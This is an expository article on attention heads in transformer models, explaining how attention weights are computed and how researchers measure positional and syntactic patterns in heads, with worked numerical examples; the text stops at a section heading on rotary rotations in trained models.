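# Linguistic and positional patterns in transformer attention heads

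## Attention heads and the patterns they can form

A transformer is a neural network that represents a text as a row of vectors, one for each small piece of the text, and repeatedly updates those vectors by mixing information between them. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and most of today's large language models descend from it. Units called attention heads do the mixing. For each piece of text, a head takes a weighted average of information from the pieces it can reach. The weights are numbers between 0 and 1 that anyone with access to the model can inspect.

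Many of the printed tables show a pattern that a person can name. One head gives nearly all its weight to the previous word, while another links objects to their verbs. Vaswani and colleagues reported such patterns in the paper that introduced the transformer. In the fifth of six layers, many heads connected the verb "making" to the distant words "more difficult", which complete the phrase. The model had learned to translate without being given a grammar. It is harder to determine whether such a pattern reveals what a head does for the model, and doing so requires some technical tools.

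### Tokens, layers and heads

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are common words or fragments of rarer ones. BERT, the Google model that most early studies of attention patterns examined, has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018, *BERT*). *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) tested BERT against grammar on newspaper text in which about 8% of words were split into more than one token. BERT's input also contains marker tokens that do not correspond to any word. One opens every input, and a separator closes each passage.

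Each token starts as a vector (768 numbers in the smaller BERT) and passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has a set of attention heads that work in parallel, and a feed-forward network. The feed-forward network processes each position separately, so information moves between tokens only through attention. The smaller BERT has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 heads in all.

### How a head computes its weights

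Write xᵢ for the vector of token i as it enters a layer. The head multiplies it by three matrices, WQ, WK and WV, whose entries the model learns in training:

qᵢ = WQ xᵢ  kᵢ = WK xᵢ  vᵢ = WV xᵢ

These are the query, the key and the value. Roughly, the query encodes what token i should match, the key encodes what a token offers for matching, and the value holds the information that will move. The attention weight that token i gives to token j is

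αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₗ exp(qᵢ·kₗ / √d)

where d is the length of the query and key vectors and the sum runs over every token l that i can reach. The head then averages the values:

oᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ

Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing too large as d increases. If the entries of q and k are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d. Without the division, long vectors would produce scores so large that one token would get almost all the weight and training would barely adjust the rest.

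In this example, an invented head with d = 4, so that √d = 2, processes the sentence "The dog chased a cat". The verb's key is (2, 0, 0, 0), each noun's key is (0, 2, 0, 0) and each article's key is (0, 0, 2, 0). Nouns have the query (3, 1, 0, 0), the verb has (0, 2, 0, 0) and the articles have all zeros. For "cat", the score with "chased" is 6/2 = 3, the score with either noun is 2/2 = 1, and the score with either article is 0. The exponentials, in sentence order, are 1, 2.718, 20.086, 1 and 2.718, which add up to 27.522. Dividing each by that total gives the bottom row of the table. The rows are the tokens that attend, and the columns are the tokens that receive attention.

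| | The | dog | chased | a | cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| dog | 0.036 | 0.099 | 0.730 | 0.036 | 0.099 |
| chased | 0.056 | 0.416 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0.416 |
| a | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| cat | 0.036 | 0.099 | 0.730 | 0.036 | 0.099 |

Every row sums to 1 because the formula divides each exponential by the row's total. This makes the output an average, but it also means that a head must distribute a full unit of attention for each token, even when the token matches nothing. In the example, the articles match nothing, so the head spreads their attention equally. *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) describes this as a forced choice among the available tokens.

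Some recent models loosen the rule, though most do not. GPT-OSS, a family of open models from OpenAI, adds a learned term to the softmax denominator of each head, and *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) characterises it as a "skip" option that takes weight away from the real tokens. If that term equalled exp(2), or 7.389, in the example, each article would give 1/12.389 = 0.081 to each token, about 0.40 in total, and the remaining 0.60 would go to no token.

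### What happens to the output

The average oᵢ is a short vector, typically 64 or 128 numbers long. The model stacks the outputs of all the heads in a layer and multiplies the stack by one more learned matrix, the output projection, which brings the result back to the full vector length. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, showed that this is the same as giving each head h its own slice of the matrix, WO⁽ʰ⁾, and adding up the results:

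new xᵢ = xᵢ + Σₕ WO⁽ʰ⁾ oᵢ⁽ʰ⁾

They call the running vector xᵢ the residual stream. Heads and feed-forward networks read from it and add to it, and at the top of the stack the model turns the final vector into a prediction. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step, layer normalization, which the analysis by Elhage and colleagues also sets aside.)

The matrices WQ and WK determine where a head attends, and WV and WO determine what it moves from there and what it adds at the destination. The attention table shows only the effect of WQ and WK. If WV mapped the vector for "chased" to nearly zero, the table would still show a weight of 0.730, but the head would add almost nothing. The weights are also harder to interpret in later layers. By the eighth layer, the vector at the position of "chased" already contains information that earlier heads brought in from other words, so a head that puts a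 large weight on that position may be using information from those words as well as from "chased".

Running several heads in parallel lets a layer move different information from different positions, which a single head would average together. Vaswani and colleagues varied the number of heads while holding the amount of computation constant. Translation quality, measured by the standard BLEU score, was 24.9 with one head per layer, 25.8 with eight and 25.4 with 32. Using more heads therefore helps up to a point, but the experiment does not show that each head does a job a person would recognise.

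### Bidirectional and autoregressive models

In the table above, every word can attend to every other. That is how a bidirectional model such as BERT works. An autoregressive model such as GPT or Llama has to predict each token from the ones before it, so it must not see ahead. The model enforces this with a mask: before taking exponentials it sets every score for a later token to minus infinity, which makes the weight exactly zero. The same invented head, with the same queries and keys, then gives:

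| | The | dog | chased | a | cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1.000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| dog | 0.269 | 0.731 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| chased | 0.107 | 0.787 | 0.107 | 0 | 0 |
| a | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0 |
| cat | 0.036 | 0.099 | 0.730 | 0.036 | 0.099 |

(The third row does not sum to exactly 1 because of rounding.) "Cat" still attends to its verb, which comes earlier, but "dog" cannot attend to a verb that comes later, and most of its weight now falls on itself. The link between subject and verb can appear only when "chased" attends back to "dog". Any comparison between BERT and a GPT-style model has to allow for this, because a pattern that seems to be missing may only have changed direction.

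The first token in an autoregressive model can attend only to itself, so it gives itself a weight of 1 in every head, whatever the text.

### How position enters

The rows for "dog" and "cat" in the first table are identical. The invented head's queries and keys don't depend on word order, so "A cat chased the dog" would produce the same weights, rearranged. More generally, *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026) proves that reordering the inputs to unmasked attention reorders its outputs in the same way. A model therefore needs some source of position information to tell subject from object or to find the previous word.

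The simplest source of position information is a learned position vector. The model keeps a table with one vector for each position up to a maximum length, and adds the vector for position i to the token's own vector before the first layer. BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-3 all do this. The residual stream then carries both position and meaning, and a head can use either. Vaswani and colleagues used fixed sine and cosine waves instead, and found that learned vectors worked about equally well.

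Llama and most other open autoregressive models since 2022 use rotary position encoding, which Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*, proposed. It adds nothing to the token's vector. It groups the numbers in each query and key into pairs, treats each pair as an arrow in a plane, and turns the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. The score depends on the angle between the query's arrow and the key's arrow, so only the difference in position survives: for the same query and key, tokens at positions 3 and 5 get the same score as tokens at positions 103 and 105. In the compact form that *AdaRoPE* (2026) gives, the score is

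sᵢⱼ = qᵢᵀ Rⱼ₋ᵢ kⱼ / √d

where R is the rotation for the distance j − i. Different pairs turn at different speeds, the fastest by one radian per token and the slowest by a tiny fraction of that. People often assume that attention must therefore fade with distance. Li (2026), in *Position Encoding in Transformers*, cautions that it need not, because each pair's contribution rises and falls periodically. How a head can turn these rotations into steady attention to one fixed offset is a matter for the discussion of positional heads.

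*Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1* (Liu, He and Qiu, 2026) describes a general move among open models from full attention in every layer to hybrids. Gemma 4 mixes full attention with layers whose heads attend only to a window of recent tokens. Qwen-3.5 and Kimi K3 mix it with linear attention, and Kimi K3's full-attention layers use no explicit position encoding. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) documents a similar design with three linear layers for each full one. Its linear layers compress the history into a fixed-size state instead of storing a key and value for each token, so they produce no table of weights like the ones above. In such a model, researchers can observe the patterns in this literature directly in only about a quarter of the layers.

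### Governors and dependents

Much of the research compares attention tables with grammar, usually in the form of dependency relations. A dependency relation is a labelled link between two words, one of which depends on the other. Linguists call the second word the "head" of the first. To avoid confusion with attention heads, the word here is governor. The example sentence has four such links:

| Word | Governor | Relation | Steps to governor |
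|---|---|---|---|
| The | dog | determiner | 1 right |
| dog | chased | subject | 1 right |
| chased | none (main verb) | – | – |
| a | cat | determiner | 1 right |
| cat | chased | direct object | 2 left |

Each word except the main verb has exactly one governor, but a governor can have several dependents. This asymmetry suits attention from dependent to governor. For example, "cat" can put all its weight on "chased", whereas "chased", in the first attention table, splits its weight evenly between "dog" and "cat". Clark and colleagues found that attention ran from dependent to governor for nearly all the relations that BERT's heads tracked well, and they thought this asymmetry was the likely reason.

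The last column shows that in three of the four links the governor is the next word, so a head that always attended one step to the right would score 75% on this sentence without tracking grammar. That is why studies compare each head with a fixed-offset baseline. In an autoregressive model, words cannot attend to later words, so only "cat" can attend to its governor.

### What "without explicit supervision" means

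Clark and colleagues write that such behaviour emerges "without explicit supervision for syntax or coreference". Syntax means sentence structure, and coreference means that two expressions refer to the same thing, as when "its" stands for a company mentioned earlier. Their claim is about the training signal, which takes one of three forms in this literature.

BERT was trained mainly to predict missing tokens. The training program picked 15% of the tokens at random and replaced most of them with a mask token, and the model had to predict the originals from the words on both sides. It also learned to judge whether two passages followed each other in the source. Autoregressive models predict the next token at every position. The original transformer learned from translations, with about 4.5 million sentence pairs for English and German. In each case, training adjusts all the matrices, including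 WQ and WK, to increase the probability the model gives to the correct token. It never compares attention weights with a correct answer. If a head comes to link objects to verbs, it does so because that helped with prediction, or as a by-product of something else that did.

In a separate experiment, Vaswani and colleagues trained a transformer on about 40,000 newspaper sentences paired with parse trees, and it learned to output such trees. Because this supervision was explicit, finding grammar inside that model would not be surprising. By contrast, the models in this literature are trained without parse or coreference labels. Researchers use those labels only afterwards, when they compare the models' attention tables with annotated text. The training text still contains grammatical patterns, such as word order and agreement, because people wrote it.

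### The families of patterns

Positional heads attend mainly to a token at a fixed distance, most often the one just before or just after. Other heads attend heavily to a token regardless of its meaning. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) uses the term attention sink for the most common case, "disproportionately high attention to the first position". In BERT, much of this attention goes to separator markers and punctuation. Broad heads spread their attention thinly over the whole passage. Clark and colleagues found the broadest heads in BERT's lowest layers, which conflicts with the general statement in *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* that early layers are more focused.

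Syntactic heads link words in a particular dependency relation, such as a verb and its object, clearly more often than attending to a fixed relative position would. Other heads attend based on the identity or meaning of words, linking a word to its repetitions, to related words or to an earlier mention of the same person or thing. Induction heads, which Elhage and colleagues identified in small models with at least two attention layers, find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to the token that followed it. For example, if a text begins with "Ada Lovelace" and "Ada" appears again, an induction head at the second "Ada" attends to "Lovelace". These categories describe patterns more than heads, since one head can show a grammatical pattern on some words and default to a separator token for the rest.

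## Measuring what a head attends to

Researchers have to turn a head's attention weights into a score and compare it with what a simpler explanation would predict before they call the head positional or syntactic. Several choices in this process can change how the head is classified.

### From token weights to word weights

A tokenizer may split a word into several tokens, so attention between tokens has to be converted to attention between words before it can be compared with grammatical relations. Clark and colleagues added up the attention weights to a split word's tokens and averaged the weights from its tokens.

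Suppose a tokenizer splits "chipmunk" into "chip" and "munk" in the sentence "The dog chased a chipmunk". The row for "chased" assigns 0.35 to "dog", 0.25 to each piece of "chipmunk" and 0.05 to each of the other three words. The top token is "dog", but the top word is "chipmunk" because its pieces add up to 0.50. If "chip" assigns 0.60 to "chased" and "munk" assigns it 0.20, then "chipmunk" assigns it the average, 0.40. Each word's row still sums to 1.

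Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, added the rows instead of averaging them. Some rows then sum to more than 1, but the word with the highest weight in each row stays the same. Raganato and Tiedemann (2018), in *An Analysis of Encoder Representations in Transformer-Based Machine Translation*, avoided the conversion by training translation models on whole words.

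### The most-attended-word test

For each word, the researcher finds the other word that receives the most weight and treats it as the head's guess. The next step is to compare the guesses with a treebank, a collection of sentences annotated with their grammatical links. Limisiewicz, Rosa and Mareček (2020), in *Universal Dependencies According to BERT*, write the score for one relation as

accuracy = (pairs (i, j) where j has the largest weight in row i) / (all pairs (i, j) with that relation)

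They compute it twice, once from dependent to governor and once the other way.

The score depends only on which word receives the most attention. Studies usually leave out marker tokens such as the separator, so a word that puts 0.95 of its attention on the separator and 0.03 on its governor can still count as a success. Clark and colleagues found that leaving the markers out made little difference for most heads. A more serious limit is that the denominator contains only pairs that have the relation. A head that linked every noun to the nearest verb would score well on direct objects, and its identical links from subjects would not lower that score.

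Measured accuracy also depends on the treebank's conventions. In "the cat is an animal", the standard annotation makes "animal" the main word, but BERT's heads tend to treat "is" as the main word. Limisiewicz and colleagues changed the annotation of this and two other constructions to match what they had seen in the attention tables. Their accuracy for finding a verb's subject was 76.0% with the changes and 70.1% without them. Changing the annotation is reasonable if the aim is to describe BERT's own version of grammar, but it also means that the heads are scored against a standard adjusted to match them.

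Autoregressive models need one more adjustment because only the later word of a pair can attend to the earlier one. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, used the strongest link to or from each word. The weights in these two directions differ in scale. In a 1,024-token text, the tenth token gives an average weight of 0.1 to each token it can attend to, but receives only about 0.002 from each later token. Aoyama and Wilcox tried correcting for this difference, got similar results and kept the raw weights. *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning* (2026) adapts their method to find heads that attend to words such as "the" and "of".

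### The fixed-offset baseline

The fixed-offset baseline shows which heads track only distance. Suppose a researcher tests two heads on 200 adjectives and counts how often each adjective attends most to the noun it modifies. In 150 cases, the noun is the next word, as in "muddy dog". In the other 50, something comes between them, as in "muddy, tired dog".

| | Noun is the next word (150) | Noun is further away (50) | All (200) |
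|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess the next word | 150 | 0 | 150 (75%) |
| Head A | 147 | 9 | 156 (78%) |
| Head B | 138 | 42 | 180 (90%) |

A rule that always picks the next word finds an adjective's noun in 75% of cases, so head A's 78% is little evidence that it tracks grammar. Head A also misses the noun in 41 of the 50 cases where the rule fails, so it is probably a next-word head. Head B does slightly worse than the rule where the rule succeeds, but it attends to the noun in 42 of the 50 cases where the rule fails, which position alone cannot explain.

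Real heads can look like head A. For noun compounds such as "stock market", the best head that Clark and colleagues found scored 70.4%, and the best fixed offset scored 70.2%. Researchers have not agreed on how far a head must exceed the baseline to count as syntactic. *The heads hypothesis* (Pande, Budhraja and colleagues, 2021) notes that Elena Voita and colleagues required a 10% advantage, while Clark and colleagues looked for a substantial advantage but set no threshold.

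The fixed offset is also an easy baseline to beat, because it uses no information about the words. Clark and colleagues used a stronger baseline in a different kind of test. They trained a small classifier to predict each word's governor from the weights of all 144 BERT heads and pretrained word vectors, and it was right for 77% of words. A small network given the word vectors and the distances between words, but no attention weights, reached 58%. Always guessing the next word gave 26%. Much of English grammar can therefore be guessed from the words and their spacing, so the attention weights' contribution is better measured as the 19 points above 58% than as the 51 points above 26%.

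### Random weights and the best of many heads

A second control is to run the same test on a model with random weights, because any success there cannot come from training. When Clark and colleagues repeated the classifier experiment on a BERT with trained word and position vectors but random weights elsewhere, accuracy fell from 77% to 30%.

Htut and colleagues applied the most-attended-word test to a fully random copy of the larger BERT, which has 24 layers of 16 heads. Its best head scored between 11% and 22%, depending on the relation, while a blind guess in a 21-word sentence is right 5% of the time. The scores are higher partly because the researchers ignored the direction of the links, which gives each pair two chances, and partly because they reported the best of 384 heads.

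Selection inflates scores even when every head is equally useless. Suppose each head finds the right word 10% of the time, by luck, and the heads' errors are independent. The binomial distribution then gives the average score of the best head:

| Cases of the relation in the test text | One head | Best of 144 | Best of 384 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 27% | 29% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 13% | 13% |

With 1,000 cases the problem nearly disappears, but with 30 the best head looks almost three times as good as it is. Rare relations are therefore the ones to distrust. The highest score in the random model of Htut and colleagues, 22.2%, was for clauses that serve as subjects. Every percentage they report for that relation is a multiple of 1/27, so the test text probably contained only 27 examples. (Real heads are not independent, since those in the same layer often behave alike, so the true inflation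 is somewhat smaller than in the table.)

The remedy is to choose the head on one text and score it on another. Limisiewicz and colleagues chose heads on 1,000 sentences from the European Parliament and scored them on a separate treebank of news and Wikipedia text. For most relations that do not involve whole clauses, ten annotated sentences were enough to choose heads that beat the positional baseline. Aoyama and Wilcox, by contrast, choose and score the best head for each relation on the same word pairs. This matters less for their purpose of finding when in training the score jumps than it would for a claim about a head's accuracy.

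### Extracting whole trees

The most-attended-word test treats each link separately, so the links may not form a parse tree. In the first attention table for "The dog chased a cat", "dog" attends most to "chased", and "chased" attends most to "dog" and "cat" equally. If the most-attended word is taken as the governor, "dog" and "chased" would each depend on the other. A parse tree cannot contain such a loop because one word, the root, has no governor, and following the governors from any other word leads to the root.

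Raganato and Tiedemann treated a head's table as a network in which each weight is the strength of a possible link, and searched for the maximum spanning tree, the tree with the largest total weight. The Chu-Liu-Edmonds algorithm first takes the strongest link for every word except the root. If some of these links form a loop, it merges the looped words into one point, finds the replacement link that would break the loop with the smallest loss of weight, and repeats until no loops are left.

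The algorithm needs a root, which can't be reliably identified from the weights. Every row sums to 1, including the main verb's, so no empty row marks the word without a governor. Raganato and Tiedemann supplied the true root from the treebank. This raises the score directly because the root counts as a correct word, which adds 5 percentage points in a 20-word sentence. If the other 19 words received random governors, about one of them would be right, adding another 5 points. The measured score for random weights with the true root was 10.1%, almost exactly the 10% expected from this calculation. Knowing the root can also rule out some wrong links elsewhere, as it would for "chased" and "dog".

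If the heads are given the true root, a fair baseline must have it too. A chain that links each word to the next scored 35.08% with the true root supplied. The best head in the study scored 38.87%, and it was chosen from 336 heads, 48 in the encoder of each of seven translation models. Htut and colleagues gave the true root to the heads but not to the chain, which favoured the heads, and still found that the heads had no substantial advantage.

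Combining heads works much better. Limisiewicz and colleagues applied the single-head method to BERT and got 37.2%, against 35.5% for the chain. They reached 52.0% with 48 different heads by choosing up to four for each relation and direction, averaging each group's tables, and merging the results into one table before extracting the tree. The same procedure gave 37.4% with only one head per relation and direction, so nearly all the gain came from averaging several heads. Low scores for every individual head are therefore weak evidence that the attention weights as a whole lack grammatical structure.

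### Measures that need no annotation

Treebanks cover only some languages and only the relations that linguists chose to mark. Other measures use the attention table alone. The commonest is entropy, which shows how widely a head spreads its attention from token i:

Hᵢ = −Σⱼ αᵢⱼ ln αᵢⱼ

The entropy of a row of attention weights is 0 when one token gets all the weight, and ln n when n tokens share it equally. In the earlier example, the row for "a" has an entropy of ln 5 = 1.61, and the row for "cat", which puts 0.730 on "chased", has 0.93. Raising e to the entropy gives an effective number of tokens: 5 for "a" and about 2.5 for "cat". Clark and colleagues measured an average entropy of 3.89 for BERT's opening marker in the last layer, equivalent to an even spread over about 49 tokens. Entropy does not show where the attention goes, so a previous-word head and a head fixed on the first token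 can have the same low value.

Ratios are more specific. The researcher names some target tokens, such as the previous one, and divides the attention they receive by what an even spread would give them. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, defines selectivity as

selectivity = attention to the targets / (1 / (T − k))

for a text of T tokens with k targets. In a 256-token text with one target, a weight of 0.12 gives a selectivity of 30.6, just above the threshold of 30 that Xu uses to assign a head to a class. The formula cannot give more than T − k, or 255 here. Xu nevertheless reports values above a million for some previous-token heads, so the actual calculation probably divided by the attention measured on other tokens. Thresholds like these do not carry over between studies unless the denominators match.

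To measure how high selectivity gets by chance, Xu computed it for random target positions, drawn 500 times in each model, and used the 99th percentile as a noise floor. In three models with about a billion active parameters, the share of heads whose selectivity for the induction pattern exceeded this floor ranged from 4.7% to 27.3%. Xu also points out that testing heads for many candidate patterns creates a multiple-testing problem, the same selection effect that comes from searching many heads.

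Pande and colleagues used a similar ratio for BERT, but warned against averaging it over texts because a few extreme inputs pulled the average above the threshold for some heads. They instead assigned a role only if a statistical test on 1,000 inputs supported a true mean above 3. Even so, on average 71% of the heads that passed the test for a grammatical relation also passed it for attending to nearby tokens. A ratio does not replace the fixed-offset baseline, because it compares attention to the targets with an even spread of attention. A next-word head will therefore have a high ratio for any relation that usually points to the next word.

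The result also depends on the text, because a head's role changes with the input. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) therefore classifies heads on the inputs of the task under study. In the same paper, 86.9% of heads kept their labels under a different definition of the induction measure, and about one in eight changed.

To compare two heads without naming any pattern, Clark and colleagues used the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For a given token, let P and Q be the two heads' rows of weights and M their average. Then

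JS(P, Q) = ½ Σⱼ Pⱼ ln(Pⱼ / Mⱼ) + ½ Σⱼ Qⱼ ln(Qⱼ / Mⱼ)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence between two heads' attention rows for a token is 0 if the rows are identical and ln 2, about 0.69, if they share no tokens. Summing it over all the tokens in a text gives a distance between the heads, and heads separated by small distances form clusters. The measure does not account for how close the attended positions are to each other, so a head that always attends one word back is as far from a head that always attends two words back as it is from one that always attends to the first token.

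In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) proposed using the head's own average behaviour as the reference point instead. They used a large body of text to estimate how much each type of token usually attends to each other type, and what the head usually adds as a result. A head's mean-field deviation is the gap between that prediction and its actual output in a particular text. They ranked heads by this gap without using any labels, and known induction heads and similar heads clustered near the top. The ranking shows which heads respond to context, but what each one responds to still has to be worked out separately.

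### Weighting attention by what it moves

Measures based on weights alone ignore the size of the value vectors. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed multiplying each weight by the length of the vector that it scales. If f(xⱼ) = WO vⱼ is the value vector after the output projection, the measure is

‖αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)‖ = αᵢⱼ ‖f(xⱼ)‖

Suppose a head gives an attention weight of 0.80 to a separator whose vector has length 0.5, and 0.15 to a verb whose vector has length 4. The verb then contributes more than the separator (0.60 versus 0.40), even though it gets less attention.

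In BERT, this correction matters most for the tokens with the largest weights. Kobayashi and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.69 between weight and vector length for separators, so heavily weighted separators tended to have short vectors. For ordinary words, the correlation was only −0.06. Common words also had shorter vectors. A word's frequency rank had a correlation of 0.75 with vector length but almost none with attention weight, so this pattern is not visible from the weights alone.

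They also tested the measure's error on a task with known answers, matching German words to their English translations inside a translation model.

| Best layer | Error using weights | Error using weighted vector lengths |
|---|---|---|
| Match to the word being produced | 47.7% | 41.4% |
| Match to the word just entered | 29.8% | 25.0% |

Weighting by length helped in both rows, but the choice of which English word an attention row belongs to made a bigger difference, about 18 points with plain weights. Weighting by length also ignores direction. Two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel when the head adds them, and a long vector may point in a direction that later layers do not use.

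### Classifying a head from its parameters

Every method described so far requires running the model on some text. A head may behave differently on other text, but its matrices stay the same. In *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, Elhelo and Geva (2024) multiplied a head's value and output matrices by the model's input and output vocabulary tables. The product has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, and each entry shows how strongly the head would promote one token in the output if it attended to another.

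To test for a relation such as country to capital, they collected pairs like (France, Paris) and counted how often the second token was among the k highest entries in the first token's row. For most relations k was 10, or 25 in Llama models, which have larger vocabularies. They classified a head as implementing a relation if this happened for at least 15% of pairs, a threshold they set after comparing trained heads with random ones. In Llama-3.1 8B, the scores for most relations correlated with the heads' outputs at between 0.71 and 0.95 when the attended word appeared without context. The correlations were weaker for some relations in a real prompt, falling from 0.67 to 0.36 for matching a word to its last letter. In most of their tests, removing the heads that the method identified for a relation hurt the corresponding task more than removing random heads did.

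The method leaves out the query and key matrices, so it shows what a head would copy or promote, but not where it attends. It cannot identify a previous-word head, because it describes heads by pairs of vocabulary items and "previous" is a relation between positions. It also finds little in early layers.

Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, used parameters to ask which heads can pass information to each other. In GPT-2 small, the residual stream has 768 dimensions, and each head writes into only 64 of them. A later head's queries, keys and values likewise each depend on 64 dimensions. The projection kernel measures the overlap between two such subspaces by adding up the squared cosines of the 64 angles between them:

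PK = Σᵢ cos² θᵢ

The overlap score runs from 0, for no overlap, to 64, for identical subspaces. Two random subspaces would average 64²/768, or about 5.3, so values well above that suggest a channel between the heads. In a small two-layer model, the overlap was large only between the two strongest previous-token heads and the strongest induction head. An older score from Elhage and colleagues, which gives more weight to the strongest directions, clearly identified only one of those two pairs. The labels "previous-token" and "induction" still came from running the heads on text, so analyzing the parameters did not replace measuring attention patterns.

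Classifying heads one at a time also assumes that a head is the right unit. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits a model's attention matrices into components with specialised roles, which can span several heads. Every query and key component had some weight in more than one head. The paper calls this weak evidence that computations are spread across heads, since a component can have small weights in a head without doing anything important there. If it holds up, even perfect scores for individual heads would miss some computations.

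## Heads that attend to a fixed relative position

A previous-token head gives most of each token's attention to the token just before it. In the attention table, its large weights form a stripe one step to the left of the main diagonal. This invented head from an autoregressive model shows the pattern on the earlier example sentence:

| | The | dog | chased | a | cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
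| dog | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| chased | 0.02 | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| a | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0 |
| cat | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.93 | 0.03 |

The top row is an exception because the first token can only attend to itself. The words don't affect the pattern, so "A cat chased the dog" would produce the same stripe.

A next-token head produces a stripe on the opposite side of the diagonal from a previous-token head, but the causal mask rules out next-token heads in autoregressive models. Some heads attend mainly to the current token, which produces a stripe on the diagonal itself. Local-window heads spread their attention over several neighbouring tokens and produce a thick band. For all of these heads, relative position is measured in tokens rather than words, so if "chipmunk" is split into "chip" and "munk", the previous token for "munk" is "chip".

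### Early counts in BERT and in translation models

Clark and colleagues ran BERT on 1,000 passages from Wikipedia and averaged each head's attention to neighbouring tokens. Four of the 144 heads, in layers 2, 4, 7 and 8, put more than half of their attention on the previous token. Five heads, two in layer 2 and one each in layers 1, 3 and 6, put more than half on the next token. Most heads gave little attention to the current token.

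In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) studied models that translate English into Russian, German and French, focusing on the encoder, the half of the model that processes the source sentence. They called a head positional if its largest attention weight fell on the same relative position at least 90% of the time. That position was always one token back or one token ahead. For all three target languages, the largest weight averaged more than 0.8 in every positional head, excluding the end-of-sentence marker. When Voita and colleagues pruned the encoder, positional heads were among the last to be removed.

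A head can meet one criterion and fail the other. A head that always gives 0.30 of its attention to the previous token and at most 0.05 to any other token meets the 90% rule, but its average is far below one half. Another head might give 0.95 to the previous token in 60% of cases and nothing in the rest. Its average is 0.57, so it would be in the BERT count, but it fails the 90% rule.

### How learned position vectors can produce a stripe

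A head that compares only the words cannot reliably attend to a fixed relative position. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* with a text made of a start marker followed by the same token twice. Without position information, the two copies have identical keys, so the last token must give them equal weights, at most half each. The proof covers a single head on its own. In a deeper layer, the vectors may already carry some information about order, because the causal mask lets each token attend to a different set of earlier tokens.

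In BERT and GPT-2, each token's starting vector is the sum of a word part, eᵢ, and a learned position part, pᵢ. Leaving aside layer normalization and the division by √d, the score in the first layer is

(WQ(eᵢ + pᵢ)) · (WK(eⱼ + pⱼ)) = (terms that involve words) + (WQ pᵢ) · (WK pⱼ)

The last term does not depend on the text. If it peaks at j = i − 1 and outweighs the terms that involve words, the result is a previous-token head.

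The sine and cosine waves of the original transformer give the simplest example of how this term could peak there. Take a single wave, with pᵢ = (cos gi, sin gi). If WQ leaves this pair unchanged and WK rotates it forward by the angle g, the term becomes cos(g(i − j − 1)), which is largest when j is one step before i. Learned vectors do not come with this regular structure, so training has to find vectors and matrices that line up at every position in the table. After the first layer, the position signal is also mixed with the outputs that earlier heads and feed-forward networks have added to the residual stream.

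### How rotary encoding produces a stripe

Rotary encoding builds the rotation into the attention score itself, by turning pairs of numbers in each query and key like arrows. In one such pair, let the query's arrow have length a and angle β, and the key's length b and angle γ. If the pair turns by g radians per token, the query at position i points at β + ig and the key at position j at γ + jg. Their dot product is

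ab cos((i − j)g + β − γ)

If the lengths and angles are the same for every token, only the distance i − j can change the score. Now let the key's arrow start ahead of the query's by Δg, so that γ = β + Δg. The score becomes

ab cos((i − j − Δ)g)

which reaches its maximum, ab, at a distance of Δ tokens. With Δ = 1 this is a previous-token head, and with Δ = 0 it is a head that attends to the current token.

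The table shows this for the eighth token of a text, with Δ = 1. One version of the head uses a single pair that turns one radian per token, with ab = 10 after the division by √d. The other splits the same strength equally between that pair and a second pair that turns half as fast.

| Steps back | Score, one pair | Weight, one pair | Score, two pairs | Weight, two pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.40 | 0.006 | 7.09 | 0.049 |
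| 1 | 10.00 | 0.591 | 10.00 | 0.902 |
| 2 | 5.40 | 0.006 | 7.09 | 0.049 |
| 3 | −4.16 | 0.000 | 0.62 | 0.000 |
| 4 | −9.90 | 0.000 | −4.60 | 0.000 |
| 5 | −6.54 | 0.000 | −5.35 | 0.000 |
| 6 | 2.84 | 0.000 | −2.59 | 0.000 |
| 7 | 9.60 | 0.397 | −0.15 | 0.000 |

With one pair, the token seven steps back gets almost 0.40 of the attention, because it is six steps from the peak and six radians is nearly a full turn (6.28). The slower pair cancels this echo but also widens the peak, so attention to the target's immediate neighbours rises from 0.006 to 0.049. In a longer text, a new echo would appear 14 steps back, with a score of 9.42, and the head would need more pairs to suppress it.

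Barbero and colleagues prove that, for any fixed text length, this construction lets a head put as close to all of its attention weight as required on the current or the previous token. A nonzero whole number of radians never equals a whole number of turns, so the scores of other tokens can come close to the target token's score but never reach it. Longer query and key vectors widen the gap.

### Which rotations trained models use

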